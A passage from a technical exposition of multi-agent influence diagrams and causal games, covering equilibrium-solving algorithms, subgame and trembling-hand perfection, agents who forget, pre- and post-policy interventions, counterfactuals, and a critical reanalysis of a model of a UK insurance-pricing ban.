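An agent may own decisions in several components. Koller and Milch proved that, if every agent has perfect recall, an agent can't gain by changing its rules in several components at once when no change within a single component helps. Suppose an agent makes such a change, and consider the changed component that the algorithm solved earliest. The other changed components are irrelevant to it, so its original rules are still at least as good as the new ones, and restoring them can't lower the agent's payoff. The same holds for each later component in turn, until the agent is back at its original policy. That policy was therefore at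 least as good as the changed one, so the algorithm's output is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

### A road with 34 plots

To measure the savings, Koller and Milch invented a game in which workers build a road from north to south, with plots of land on both sides. When the road reaches a plot, its owner puts up one of three types of building. The owner knows privately what the land is suited to and can see the two buildings immediately to the north, one on each side of the road. The owner's payoff depends on their building, the land, and the buildings to the north, south and across the road.

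The graph grows in proportion to the number of plots, because each decision has at most three parents. The other forms grow much faster. With four plots, the game tree has 3⁸ = 6,561 endings. Each of the two southern owners has 27 possible situations to plan for and hence 3²⁷ pure strategies, while each of the two northern owners has 3³. The payoff table therefore has 3⁶⁰ cells, or about 4 × 10²⁸. (The figure printed in the paper, 4.7 × 10²⁷, is a ninth of what its own formula gives.)

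An owner has to predict the decisions of the owner across the road and the one to the south, but not those of the neighbours to the north, whose buildings are already visible. Each component of the relevance graph is therefore a pair of facing plots, and the algorithm starts with the southernmost pair and works north. For each pair, it needs a tree that splits on six variables: the two decisions, the two owners' private information and the two buildings they can see. The tree has 3⁶ = 729 endings, however long the road is.

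Koller and Milch used a standard game solver, Gambit, for the small trees. Solving the game for a road with 34 plots took about 1 hour and 21 minutes on 2001 computers. The full game tree would have 3⁶⁸ endings (about 3 × 10³²). They report that the solving time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

The experiment couldn't compare running times with a rival method, because a tree of that size would not fit in any computer. The road also suits the algorithm unusually well. If the owners couldn't see the buildings to their north, each would have to predict neighbours in both directions. All 34 decisions would then form one component, and splitting the game by relevance would save no computation. The experiment shows that splitting can save an enormous amount of computation when the components are small, but we can't infer from an invented road how often real games have small components.

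In 2021, Hammond and colleagues adapted the algorithm and published it in PyCID, an open-source Python library. For a component with a single decision, their version compares the expected utilities of the available actions. It passes larger components to Gambit as trees. Each tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed variables in its component, rather than in the whole game. They argue that this method is never slower than solving the equivalent tree for the whole game, and that it is exponentially faster in many games.

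### Subgames and empty threats

Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that an agent would not want to carry out. The taxi game has three equilibria in pure policies:

- The first taxi goes to the expensive hotel, and the second always goes wherever the first did not.
- The first taxi goes to the cheap hotel, because the second goes to the expensive one whatever happens.
- The first taxi goes to the expensive hotel, and the second goes to the cheap one whatever happens.

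Suppose the second taxi threatens always to go to the expensive hotel. If the first taxi believes this, it should go to the cheap hotel and get 3 instead of 2, which leaves the second taxi with 5. But if the first taxi went to the expensive hotel anyway, the second would get 2 by carrying out the threat and 3 by backing down. The policy "always go to the cheap hotel" has a similar flaw, because it would give the second taxi 1 instead of 5 if the first taxi chose the cheap hotel. Neither flaw lowers the second taxi's payoff in equilibrium, because the first taxi never makes the choice that would expose it.

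Similarly, the second warehouse robot can threaten to patrol even when the first moves slowly, but carrying out the threat would give it a payoff of 5 instead of 6.

Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium in 1965 to exclude such threats. In a game tree, a subgame consists of a branching point and everything after it, as long as this doesn't split an information set. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if the agents' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the taxi game, a subgame follows each of the first taxi's choices, and only the first equilibrium in the list is subgame perfect.

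Hammond and colleagues define subgames for MAIDs through relevance. A subgame is a set of variables that meets two conditions:

- If the set contains two variables with a directed path from one to the other, it also contains everything on that path.
- If the set contains a decision, it also contains every variable that is relevant to that decision. For chance and utility variables, the test is the same as for decisions, with the new parent standing for the variable's probabilities or payoffs.

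To get a game we can solve, we also have to fix the values of any outside variables with arrows into the set. For example, the second taxi's decision and payoff form a subgame, which we can solve once for each hotel the first taxi might have chosen. A policy profile is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every such game.

The graph may contain more subgames than the tree. In the education-based job market, three sets of variables smaller than the whole graph contain a decision and meet the conditions for a subgame: the hiring system's decision and the firm's payoff, those two plus the worker's payoff, and every variable except temperament. The tree has no subgame smaller than itself because it splits on temperament first, and the hiring system can't observe temperament, so each of the system's information sets includes nodes from both halves of the tree.

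This affects which equilibria subgame perfection excludes. With the payoffs given above, there is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the system rejects everyone, graduates included. The workers have no reason to study if graduates don't get jobs, and the firm loses nothing by rejecting graduates because it never meets one. But the threat to reject graduates is not credible, since hiring one would be worth 3 to the firm. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium in the graph but not in the tree, where the only subgame is the whole game.

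Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the graph is also subgame perfect in the corresponding tree, but the converse doesn't always hold. They also give an example in which the graph has four proper subgames and the tree has none. The two decisions in this example are irrelevant to each other, so we can solve either one first. One of the graph's subgames leaves out a later decision, which can't happen in a tree because a subgame there always includes everything that comes afterwards.

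### Allowing for mistakes

Subgame perfection doesn't help when all the decisions depend on one another, because there are no smaller subgames to check. Selten also proposed trembling-hand perfection, which tests whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes. We require every agent to take each action with at least some tiny probability, find an equilibrium of this modified game, and let these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if we can reach it as a limit in this way.

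Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with two governments whose security agencies each use an algorithm to decide whether to launch a cyberattack on the other. The first agency's payoff is listed first.

| | Second agency attacks | Second agency holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **First agency attacks** | −2, −2 | 0, −4 |
| **First agency holds back** | −4, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both agencies attack and one in which both hold back. Suppose both intend to hold back, but each attacks by mistake with a small probability ε. The expected utility is then −2ε for attacking and −4ε for holding back, so each agency prefers to attack. This is true however small ε is, so mutual attack is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, although it is worse for both agencies than mutual restraint.

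Hammond and colleagues prove that the tree and the graph have the same trembling-hand perfect equilibria. Trembling-hand perfection also excludes the equilibrium in which the firm rejects all graduates, because if a few workers go to university by mistake, the firm meets some graduates and does better by hiring them. Someone who works with trees can therefore exclude that equilibrium too, but needs a more demanding concept than subgame perfection.

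### When relevance runs in a circle

The relevance graph of the original job-market game has arrows in both directions between its two decisions, so they form a single component. The algorithm therefore has to solve the whole game at once, as it would without the graph. The same is true of any game in which everyone has to predict everyone else. Nobody knows a method that finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in all such games. For Koller and Milch, the most pressing open question about their algorithm was whether independences within a component could also save time.

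Hammond and colleagues point out that we can often delete some information edges before solving a MAID, removing observations that agents don't need. This leaves each agent with fewer situations to plan for, but it can also eliminate equilibria.

Suppose two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and both can see a light that turns red or green at random. A driver gets 1 for crossing alone, 0 for waiting, and −9 if both try to cross. The light doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so we might delete the arrows from it to the two drivers' decisions. Any equilibrium of this reduced game is still an equilibrium when the drivers can see the light, because a driver gains nothing by watching it if the other ignores it. In the reduced game's equilibria, either one driver always crosses and the other always waits, or each crosses with probability 0.1 and averages 0. But deleting the arrows removes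 the equilibrium in which one driver crosses on green and the other on red, where each averages 0.5. This may not matter if we need only one equilibrium, but it does if we want to know everything that rational agents might do.

### Agents who forget

In a causal graph, an agent has perfect recall if, for any two of its decisions, the later one has information edges from the earlier one and from everything the agent observed when making it. Observing these variables blocks every path from the earlier decision rule to the payoffs that the later decision affects, so the agent never needs to know its earlier rules to choose well later.

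A weaker condition, sufficient recall, requires only that the relevance graph has no cycle among any one agent's own decisions. For example, a gardener sets the heating in a greenhouse on Monday, forgets the setting, and chooses a new one on Tuesday after reading the thermometer. If only Tuesday's temperature and setting matter from then on, the gardener can choose the best setting on Tuesday without knowing the rule used to choose Monday's. The gardener therefore has sufficient recall but not perfect recall. Every MAID in which all agents have sufficient recall has at least one Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, where each agent randomises separately at each decision.

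If agents forget things that matter, there may be no such equilibrium. Suppose a smuggler sends two couriers past a guard, each carrying half of a machine. The couriers can't contact each other, and each chooses the northern or the southern road. The guard can watch only one road. If both couriers take the unwatched road, the smuggler gets 1 and the guard gets −1. Otherwise, both get 0. In the MAID, both couriers' decisions belong to the smuggler, and neither decision has an information edge from the other. Each courier's decision rule is relevant to the other's, so the smuggler lacks sufficient recall.

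If the guard watches the northern road more than half the time, the smuggler should send both couriers south for certain, but then the guard should watch the southern road. The reverse holds if the guard prefers the southern road. Suppose, finally, that the guard watches each road half the time. If the couriers go north with independent probabilities p and q, the smuggler succeeds with probability

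½ × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

This reaches its maximum of ½ only if both couriers are certain to take the same road, in which case the guard should always watch that road. Every case leads to a contradiction, so there is no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

An equilibrium exists if the smuggler can use a mixed policy, meaning a random choice among complete plans. The smuggler tosses a coin before the couriers leave and sends both north or both south, the guard picks a road at random, and the smuggler succeeds half the time. Since any finite MAID has finitely many pure policies, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies even when agents forget. But mixed policies require that an agent's separate decisions can all depend on the same coin toss. That is a reasonable assumption if the couriers meet before they set out, but much less so if they never meet.

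Forgetting also makes it harder to check whether a policy is optimal. Suppose the guard watches the northern road with probability 0.6 and both couriers plan to go north, which succeeds with probability 0.4. If only one courier switches to the southern road, the probability of success falls to 0, but if both switch, it rises to 0.6. Optimising one decision at a time would therefore leave the smuggler with the worse plan. Koller and Milch assumed perfect recall to rule out this problem.

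An agent can also forget whether it has already made a decision. In a well-known puzzle, a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. Always leaving gives 0, always continuing gives 1, and tossing a coin at the start to choose between these plans gives an expected utility between 0 and 1. If the driver randomises separately at each exit and continues with probability q, the expected utility is 4q(1 − q) + q², which has a maximum of 4/3 at q = 2/3. The driver therefore does best with separate randomisation at each exit, unlike the couriers, who needed a single coin toss for both decisions.

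An ordinary decision variable can't represent the driver's choices, because it takes only one value each time the game is played. Hammond and colleagues solve this by using one decision variable for the driver's rule and a separate chance variable for what the driver does at each of the two exits. Both chance variables follow the rule but can take different values.

### Games with other kinds of structure

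MAIDs are one of several compact representations of games that researchers developed around 2000 by borrowing from graphical models of probability. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006) list three others: graphical games, game networks and action-graph games. Koller and Milch compared their work with game networks, in which Pierfrancesco La Mura also used independence to break a game into parts. La Mura's independence has no direction, so if A has to predict B but B doesn't have to predict A, his method keeps them together, while a relevance graph lets us solve B first.

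In a graphical game, the nodes are agents instead of variables, and an edge means that one agent's action affects another's payoff. Suppose twenty farmers have fields in a row, each plants one of two crops, and each farmer's payoff depends only on the crops in their own field and the adjacent ones. The graphical game describes all the payoffs with 152 numbers, while a full payoff table would need about 21 million. A MAID is just as compact here, but each farmer has to predict the neighbours on both sides, so all twenty decisions form one component and Koller and Milch's algorithm can't divide them. Methods for graphical games can still work along the row from one end to the other.

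Action-graph games suit situations in which it matters how many agents take an action, but not which ones. Suppose twenty ice-cream sellers each choose one of ten places on a beach, and a seller's profit depends only on the place and the number of sellers there. An action-graph game can describe all the profits with 200 numbers, one for each combination of place and number of sellers. In a MAID, each seller's utility variable would have all twenty decisions as parents, and an ordinary table for it would need 10²⁰ entries unless the modeller added variables that count the sellers at each place.

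## What happens when someone changes the game, and who can react?

A Nash equilibrium describes how rational agents might play a game as it stands. Regulators and designers more often want to know how the agents would play if the payoffs, probabilities or available information changed. The answer depends on which agents learn about the change in time to adapt.

### Why an ordinary causal model gets this wrong

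A causal Bayesian network assumes that its mechanisms are independent, meaning that one can change while the others stay the same. A mechanism is the rule or set of probabilities by which a variable gets its value from its parents. For example, if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, a smoking ban doesn't alter the gene's effect on cancer. Because of this independence, the do-operator has to replace only one factor of the joint distribution.

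This assumption fails in games, because agents choose their decision rules in response to the other mechanisms. Suppose the job market is in an equilibrium where nobody goes to university and the hiring system hires everyone, and an analyst wants to know what would happen if the share of hard workers fell from a half to a quarter. An ordinary causal model would replace P(t) but keep the hiring system's rule. It would therefore predict that the system would still hire everyone, although rejecting everyone would now be better for the system.

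The changed game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody studies and nobody gets a job. In the other, all the hard workers and two-thirds of the lazy ones study, and the system hires 40% of graduates. Non-graduates get no offers in either, although every non-graduate in the analyst's data got one.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one economic policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes.

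### Putting the mechanisms into the graph

Hammond and colleagues solve the problem by treating the mechanisms as variables. Every ordinary variable V gets an extra parent M_V, its mechanism variable. For a chance or utility variable, the value of M_V is the whole conditional distribution P(v | pa_V), and we write it Θ_V. For a decision D, the value is the decision rule, and we write it Π_D. Once we know the values m of all the mechanism variables, the ordinary variables have the same distribution as before:

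P(v | m) = ∏ P(v | pa_V, m_V).

We then complete the mechanised graph by drawing arrows into each Π_D from the mechanisms that the agent responds to. The Θ variables have no parents, because no agent chooses them. In their test for strategic relevance, Koller and Milch had already given a decision an extra parent to represent its rule. Hammond and colleagues do the same for chance and utility variables, so that the graph also shows which probabilities and payoffs matter to each agent.

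If the worker and the hiring system play best responses, the job market has these arrows between mechanisms:

| Decision rule | Mechanisms it responds to |
|---|---|
| **Worker's rule, Π₁** | Share of hard workers Θ_T, worker's payoffs Θ_U¹, system's rule Π₂ |
| **System's rule, Π₂** | Share of hard workers Θ_T, firm's payoffs Θ_U², worker's rule Π₁ |

No arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows how the system will behave doesn't need to know why. The analyst overlooked the arrow from Θ_T to Π₂.

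The arrow from Θ_T to Π₁ is more surprising, since workers already know their own temperament. It exists because a best response can include bad choices in situations that never arise. If there were no lazy workers, a best response could include any plan for them, so the set of best responses depends on whether there are any lazy workers. The arrow disappears if we require agents to choose well in every situation.

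Each of the two decision rules has an arrow to the other, so the mechanised graph has a cycle, even though there is no cycle among the ordinary variables. As with a pair of simultaneous equations, there may be one solution, several or none.

### Rationality relations

The arrows show what an agent responds to, but not how it responds. Hammond and colleagues specify this with a rationality relation r_D for each decision. For every setting of the mechanisms that Π_D responds to, r_D lists the rules the agent might choose. The list must contain at least one rule and may contain many, because agents are often indifferent between rules. If agents play best responses, a rule is on the list exactly when it maximises the agent's expected utility, given all the other mechanisms.

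A policy profile that satisfies all the relations is a rational outcome of the game. When each agent makes only one decision, the rational outcomes under best response are the Nash equilibria. When an agent makes several decisions, the rational outcomes may not be Nash equilibria, because the best-response relation applies to one decision at a time. For example, sending both couriers north satisfied the relation at each of the smuggler's decisions, even though the smuggler had a better plan available.

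Other relations can require subgame perfection, let agents settle for any rule that is almost as good as the best one, or make them choose at random. The framework therefore doesn't assume perfect rationality, but the modeller has to specify how agents choose. It does assume that all the agents know the game's true probabilities and payoffs.

### Before or after the agents choose

A causal game is a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whichever policies the agents choose. We can intervene in it at two points.

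A post-policy intervention happens once the policies are in place, so we find the equilibria of the original game and then change a variable while every agent keeps its policy. A pre-policy intervention happens while the agents can still respond, so we change a mechanism first and then find the equilibria of the new game.

Whether an intervention is post-policy depends on who knows about the change, not on when it happens. A tax that came into force years ago is still a post-policy intervention if the agents haven't heard of it.

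In the job market example, a and b are the system's probabilities of hiring a graduate and a non-graduate. In some equilibria nobody studies, b = 1, a can take any value, and the worker's expected utility is 5. In another, half of the hard workers study, a = 1, b = 4/5, and the worker's expected utility is 4. In others everybody studies, a = 1, b is at most 3/5, and the worker's expected utility is 3.5.

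Suppose someone secretly forces a worker to study. The system keeps its rule, so the worker gets a job with probability a. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, so the average cost of studying is 1.5, and the expected payoff is

5a − 1.5.

In the equilibria where some workers study, a = 1 and the answer is 3.5. When nobody studies, a can be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues print only the two ends of this range, but their list of equilibria also gives every value in between.

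A worker's expected payoff depends on whether we force them to go to university or only observe that they went. In the equilibrium where only hard workers go, a worker we observe to have gone has an expected payoff of 4. If we force a worker to go, their expected payoff is 3.5, because they may be lazy.

Now suppose that studying is compulsory and the firm knows it. Half of all graduates are then hard-working, which is enough for the system to hire every graduate. The expected payoff is 3.5 in every equilibrium.

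Hammond and colleagues also consider a public lottery that sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. Having a degree is then unrelated to temperament. Half of the applicants with a degree and half of those without one are hard-working, so the system hires everyone. Half of the workers incur the average cost of 1.5, so the expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

If the lottery were secret, the system would keep its old rule and the expected payoff would be 2.5(a + b) − 0.75. This is between 1.75 and 4.25 if nobody would otherwise have studied, 3.75 if half the hard workers would have, and between 1.75 and 3.25 if everybody would have.

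| | The firm doesn't know | The firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone has to study** | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **A lottery decides who studies** | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

Workers do best here when the firm knows about the lottery, but only because half of them are hard-working. If only a quarter were, a firm that knew about the lottery would reject everyone. Half of the workers would still pay an average of 1.75 for university, so the average payoff across all workers would be −0.875.

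Secretly overriding an agent's choice can never raise that agent's expected utility above its equilibrium level, because no agent in a Nash equilibrium can gain by deviating alone. A public change can raise it because other agents respond to the change. For example, the public lottery gives workers 4.25, more than they get in the equilibria where some or all of them study.

Setting a decision rule also differs from learning that an agent has adopted it. No equilibrium of the original game contains the lottery rule, so we can't work out what workers would get given that they had chosen it, but we can work out what they would get if it were imposed, because the intervention replaces the process by which they choose.

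### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual questions start from something that did happen. A worker didn't go to university. What would her payoff have been if she had?

As in ordinary causal models, answering this requires a function for each variable and background variables that contain all the randomness. Hammond and colleagues call a game of this kind a structural causal game. It becomes a structural causal model once the agents have chosen their policies. They adapt Pearl's three steps as follows:

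1. Take each equilibrium that is consistent with the evidence, and use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Make the change. If the agents would have known about it, work out how they would have responded.
3. Compute the result for each combination of an equilibrium in the actual world and one in the altered world.

For the worker who didn't study, we drop the equilibria where everybody studies, since they are inconsistent with the evidence. In those where nobody studies, we learn nothing about her temperament from the evidence, so the answer is again 5a − 1.5, which can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. In the remaining equilibrium, half of the hard workers and all of the lazy ones don't study, so the probability that she is hard-working is 1/3. Her expected cost of studying would have been 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. The system hires all graduates, so she would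 have got 5 − 5/3 = 10/3.

Hammond and colleagues give a single answer, 7/2, but applying their method to their own equilibria gives the whole range from −3/2 to 7/2. The error doesn't affect the definitions, but it shows how easy it is to lose track of the equilibria when working by hand.

More evidence can narrow the range. Suppose we also know that the system rejected her. That happens to non-graduates only in the equilibrium where half of the hard workers study, so we know which equilibrium the agents are playing. We learn nothing more about her temperament from the rejection, because the system couldn't observe it. The answer is therefore exactly 10/3, compared with the 0 she actually got.

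### Two choices that the game leaves open

A decision rule specifies probabilities, but not how the agent produces them. Suppose a hiring system offers jobs to 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates. It might draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and make offers to graduates whose number is below 0.8 and non-graduates whose number is below 0.5. Or it might draw two separate numbers for each applicant, one to use if the applicant is a graduate and the other to use if not. Both systems would make offers at the same rates, even in an experiment that assigned degrees at random.

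The single-draw and separate-draw models differ on counterfactuals, such as whether a non-graduate whom the system rejected would have got an offer with a degree. With a single draw, her number must have been above 0.5, so the probability is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. With separate draws, her rejection is no evidence about what would have happened to her as a graduate, so the probability is 80%.

Hammond and colleagues assume separate random draws for each situation and for each rule the agent might use, because an agent with a behavioural policy randomises afresh in every situation. They acknowledge that infinitely many other functions would produce the same probabilities. Someone could check the assumption by reading the code if the agent is a computer program, but it is much harder to check for a human decision maker. The assumption doesn't affect the job-market answers above, because in equilibrium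 at least one of a and b is always 1.

The other choice is which equilibrium the agents would have played in the altered world. This arises only for pre-policy changes, because agents keep their decision rules under post-policy changes. Hammond and colleagues describe two principles for making this choice. Under the simplicity principle, we ignore which equilibrium the agents were playing and solve the whole altered game again. Under the closest possible world principle, we keep every decision rule that the change couldn't have affected.

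Suppose two manufacturers want their plugs to be compatible and can make them either round or square. We observe that both chose round plugs, and that a shop then decided how many adapters to stock, which doesn't matter to the manufacturers. How many would the shop have stocked if adapters had been more expensive and everyone had known this? Under the simplicity principle, both manufacturers might have chosen square plugs in that case, even though the price of adapters gave them no reason to. Under the other principle, they would still have chosen round plugs.

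The second principle is more plausible here but harder to apply, because we have to trace the effects of the change through a graph with cycles. Hammond and colleagues provide an algorithm for it but use the simplicity principle in their main text. For the job market, they find under both principles that if workers who never study had instead always studied, with the firm's knowledge, their expected payoff would have been 7/2.

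A game tree can also support counterfactuals, but with the existing method, the answer can depend on the order in which the tree lists the variables. Hammond and colleagues note that we can avoid this by moving all the randomness to the top of the tree, much as a structural causal game moves it into background variables.

### When only some agents know

Many changes are known to only some of the agents. A worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota it hasn't told the worker about. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to cases like this, where each agent knows about its own subset of the changes.

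They begin by classifying interventions into four basic operations:

- giving an ordinary variable a new distribution, possibly with different parents
- fixing or replacing a mechanism, such as an agent's decision rule
- adding an ordinary variable
- removing an ordinary variable

They prove that this set is sound, meaning that each operation is a legitimate intervention, and complete, meaning that we can build any intervention from the four. The completeness proof turns one game into another by adding all the variables of the new game, removing all those of the old one and attaching the new rationality relations. This always works, but it amounts to replacing the game, so the result is weaker than it may seem. The list could also be shorter, since the first operation is equivalent to removing a variable and adding a different one, as Mishra and colleagues point out.

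The other main theorem shows that, for any set of changes and any assignment of known changes to agents, we can order basic operations so that each agent's view of the game matches the real game at some stage. If two agents know about different changes, the sequence makes the changes the first agent knows about, undoes them, and then makes the changes the second agent knows about. At each stage, an algorithm finds an equilibrium of the current game and fixes the decision rules of the agents who will learn nothing further. Fully secret and fully public changes are special cases.

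Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice's payoff comes first, and the numbers are years in prison with a minus sign.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Normally both prisoners defect, for a total payoff of −4. Now suppose Alice hears that both will go free if both cooperate, but Bob doesn't hear this. In the game Alice sees, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and Bob defects, the expected total is −4.5, so the promised reward makes the prisoners worse off on average.

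The result is fragile because, even in the game that Alice sees, defecting is as good for her as cooperating if Bob cooperates, and better if he defects. She would therefore defect if she thought there was any chance that Bob would. The result also depends on the order of the stages. Mishra and colleagues describe two orders and give −4.5 for both, but in one of them Bob's rule is already fixed when Alice chooses. Her best response to a rule of always defecting is to defect, which would make the total −4. For their algorithm to give a definite answer, the modeller therefore has to decide both what each agent knows and who responds to whom.

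The same tools describe commitment, where an agent gains by fixing its own rule in advance and letting others know. Mishra and colleagues take the following game from earlier work on commitment. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader always gets 1 more from top than from bottom, so the only equilibrium is top and left, where the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. The leader can do better still by committing to play top with some probability p. The follower is willing to play right if p is at most 2/3, and the leader then gets 3 + p. The maximum is 11/3, at p = 2/3, if the follower plays right when indifferent.

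In the mechanised graph, a commitment is a pre-policy intervention on the leader's own rule, which removes the arrows into it. It works only if the follower knows. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still plays left and the leader gets 1, which is worse than no commitment. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their payoffs give 1.)

Mishra and colleagues also use the graph to look for changes that would make one agent's rule independent of another's. For example, if the hiring system couldn't see education, it would no longer have to predict who goes to university. They propose measuring how robust a dependence is by the smallest number of ordinary variables that one would have to change to break it. We can find this number without knowing any payoffs, but fully working out how agents would behave is computationally intractable in general. They test their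 method only on small teaching examples.

### A ban on different insurance prices

The most detailed application is Hammond and colleagues' model of a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. Home insurers in the UK charged new customers a low price and raised it at renewal, so customers who stayed paid more than those who shopped around. The FCA proposed to make insurers charge new and existing customers the same price. It expected fewer customers to switch, renewal prices to fall, prices for switchers to rise, and customers to be better off on average.

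The model has two firms and a customer who already has a policy with one of them. The firms know which one, and set their prices simultaneously, in whole pounds. The customer then renews, switches or goes without insurance. Savvy customers can switch at a modest cost, inert customers never switch, and the firms can't tell them apart. Hammond and colleagues took most of their numbers from research on the UK market between 2013 and 2018:

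| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| **Cost of supplying a policy** | £206 |
| **Value of a policy to the customer** | £296 |
| **Cost of switching for a savvy customer** | £38 |
| **Savvy customers** | 72% |
| **Customers who start with firm one (an assumption)** | 60% |

In the graph, the ban removes the arrows from the customer's current firm to the two prices. It is a pre-policy intervention because the firms know about it when they set their prices.

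According to Hammond and colleagues, before the ban both firms charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244, which is £206 plus the cost of switching. After the ban, firm one charges everyone £288 and firm two charges everyone £250. They conclude that the ban would reduce switching, as the FCA expected, but would raise renewal prices and leave the average customer about £29 worse off. If the regulator also eliminated the cost of switching, both firms would charge £224 and customers would gain £20.

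These prices are not an equilibrium. At £288 and £250, firm one's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and switching, since £250 + £38 = £288, so each firm's profit depends on what those customers do. The table compares profits at the claimed prices with profits at prices £1 lower, in pounds per customer in the whole market.

| | If indifferent customers stay | If indifferent customers leave |
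|---|---|---|
| **Firm one charges £288** | 49.20 | 13.78 |
| **Firm one charges £287** | 48.60 | 48.60 |
| **Firm two charges £250** | 17.60 | 36.61 |
| **Firm two charges £249** | 35.78 | 35.78 |

The claimed prices of £288 for firm one and £250 for firm two are not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by charging £1 less. If all the indifferent customers stay with firm one, firm two should charge £249 and attract them all. If they all leave, firm one should charge £287 and keep them all. The same problem arises if only some leave, because firm two would keep its price at £250 only if more than 95% left, and firm one would keep its price at £288 only if fewer than 2% did.

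No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium after the ban either. If nobody switches, at least one firm can raise its price without losing customers, until both prices are close to £296. Firm two then does better by cutting its price to £257 and taking firm one's savvy customers. If savvy customers switch, the cheaper firm can raise its price until they are almost indifferent, and the more expensive firm can then win them back by cutting its price slightly. An equilibrium would require the firms to randomise their prices, which Hammond and colleagues excluded by assuming pure strategies.

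The other results have similar problems. Before the ban, £206 and £244 form a Nash equilibrium if indifferent customers stay. But Hammond and colleagues also count outcomes where savvy customers leave, and they use an average over these outcomes to calculate the fall in switching, 14.4 percentage points. If all of a firm's savvy customers left at £244, it would earn £10.64 per existing customer, but it could earn £37 by charging £243 and keeping them all. Without a cost of switching, £224 is not an equilibrium because at least one firm gains by charging £223.

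The case therefore illustrates the method but is not evidence about the ban. It shows how to turn a regulator's informal expectations into precise quantities, and how to mark in the graph what the firms can respond to. Hammond and colleagues describe the model as highly simplified. They suggest adding more firms, different costs, different degrees of savviness and repeated purchases, and they concede that pure strategies are unrealistic. An economist could also analyze a pre-policy intervention with a game tree, since in a game this small, as they point out, it amounts to solving a slightly different game.

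### What a set of answers is worth

When a game has many equilibria, a causal question about it may have many answers. Hammond and colleagues report all of them, so we can ask whether something holds in every equilibrium or in at least one, or what the highest and lowest values are.

A wide range of possible outcomes can still support a firm conclusion. If someone secretly forced a worker to study, we could predict only that her payoff would lie between −1.5 and 3.5. But we know that being forced to study wouldn't make the average worker better off, because this is true within each equilibrium. Such comparisons are straightforward for post-policy changes, where the same equilibrium applies before and after.

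Pre-policy changes are harder to evaluate, even when the outcome of the new game is clear. The public lottery always gives workers 4.25, but whether this is an improvement depends on which equilibrium they were in before. They lose 0.75 if nobody was studying, gain 0.25 if half of the hard workers were, and gain 0.75 if everyone was. A government would have to find out which equilibrium the market is currently in to know whether the lottery helps.

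Evidence about behaviour can settle that, but if nobody goes to university, it can't show how the hiring system treats graduates. That treatment determines the result of forcing someone to study, so an investigator would have to send the system a test application or inspect its code.

Trembling-hand perfection, a stricter concept of equilibrium, doesn't narrow the range in this case. Suppose nobody means to study, but lazy workers end up at university by mistake twice as often as hard-working ones. A third of these graduates are then hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent, so it can hire them with any probability. If both types make the mistake equally often, half of the graduates are hard-working, the firm hires them all, and the answer is 3.5. The range shrinks to a single value only if we add an assumption about how often each type makes mistakes.

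Averaging over equilibria has the same weakness. Hammond and colleagues give each outcome of the insurance game equal weight, and the algorithm of Mishra and colleagues picks an equilibrium at random. But the result depends on what we weight equally. For the secretly forced worker, we could treat all values of a as equally likely when nobody studies, which gives an average of 1 for those equilibria. If we then weight the three families equally, the overall average is about 2.7. If we spread the weight evenly over all the individual equilibria, the isolated one where half of the hard workers study gets no weight. The game gives us no reason to prefer either method. Settable systems, a related framework, avoid the problem by requiring the modeller to specify how agents arrive at one equilibrium. This gives a definite answer but requires knowledge that we may not have.

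Mishra and colleagues use a cautious standard for deciding whether to make a change. They count a change as a success if the worst equilibrium of the new game is at least as good as the best equilibrium of the old one. In their example, the goal is to maximise a worker's chance of getting a job. Making everyone hard-working succeeds because it raises the chance to 1 in every equilibrium. Leaving the job market alone fails because the chance is only 17/20 in the equilibrium where half of the hard workers study. (They print 9/10, which is the figure for hard workers alone.) A change that passes this test is safe whichever equilibrium the agents play, but many useful changes would fail it, including the public lottery, which gives workers less than the 5 they get in the best equilibrium of the original game.

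## How does the graph show what agents want to learn, influence, signal or hide?

The people who design or regulate a system often know which variables affect which others, but not the exact probabilities and payoffs. They may still want to know whether a hiring system would use an applicant's race, or whether a website would gain by changing its users' opinions. The graph's arrows can rule out some of these possibilities before anyone computes an equilibrium. The strongest results are for a single agent with a single decision, so we begin there.

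### Four incentives for one agent

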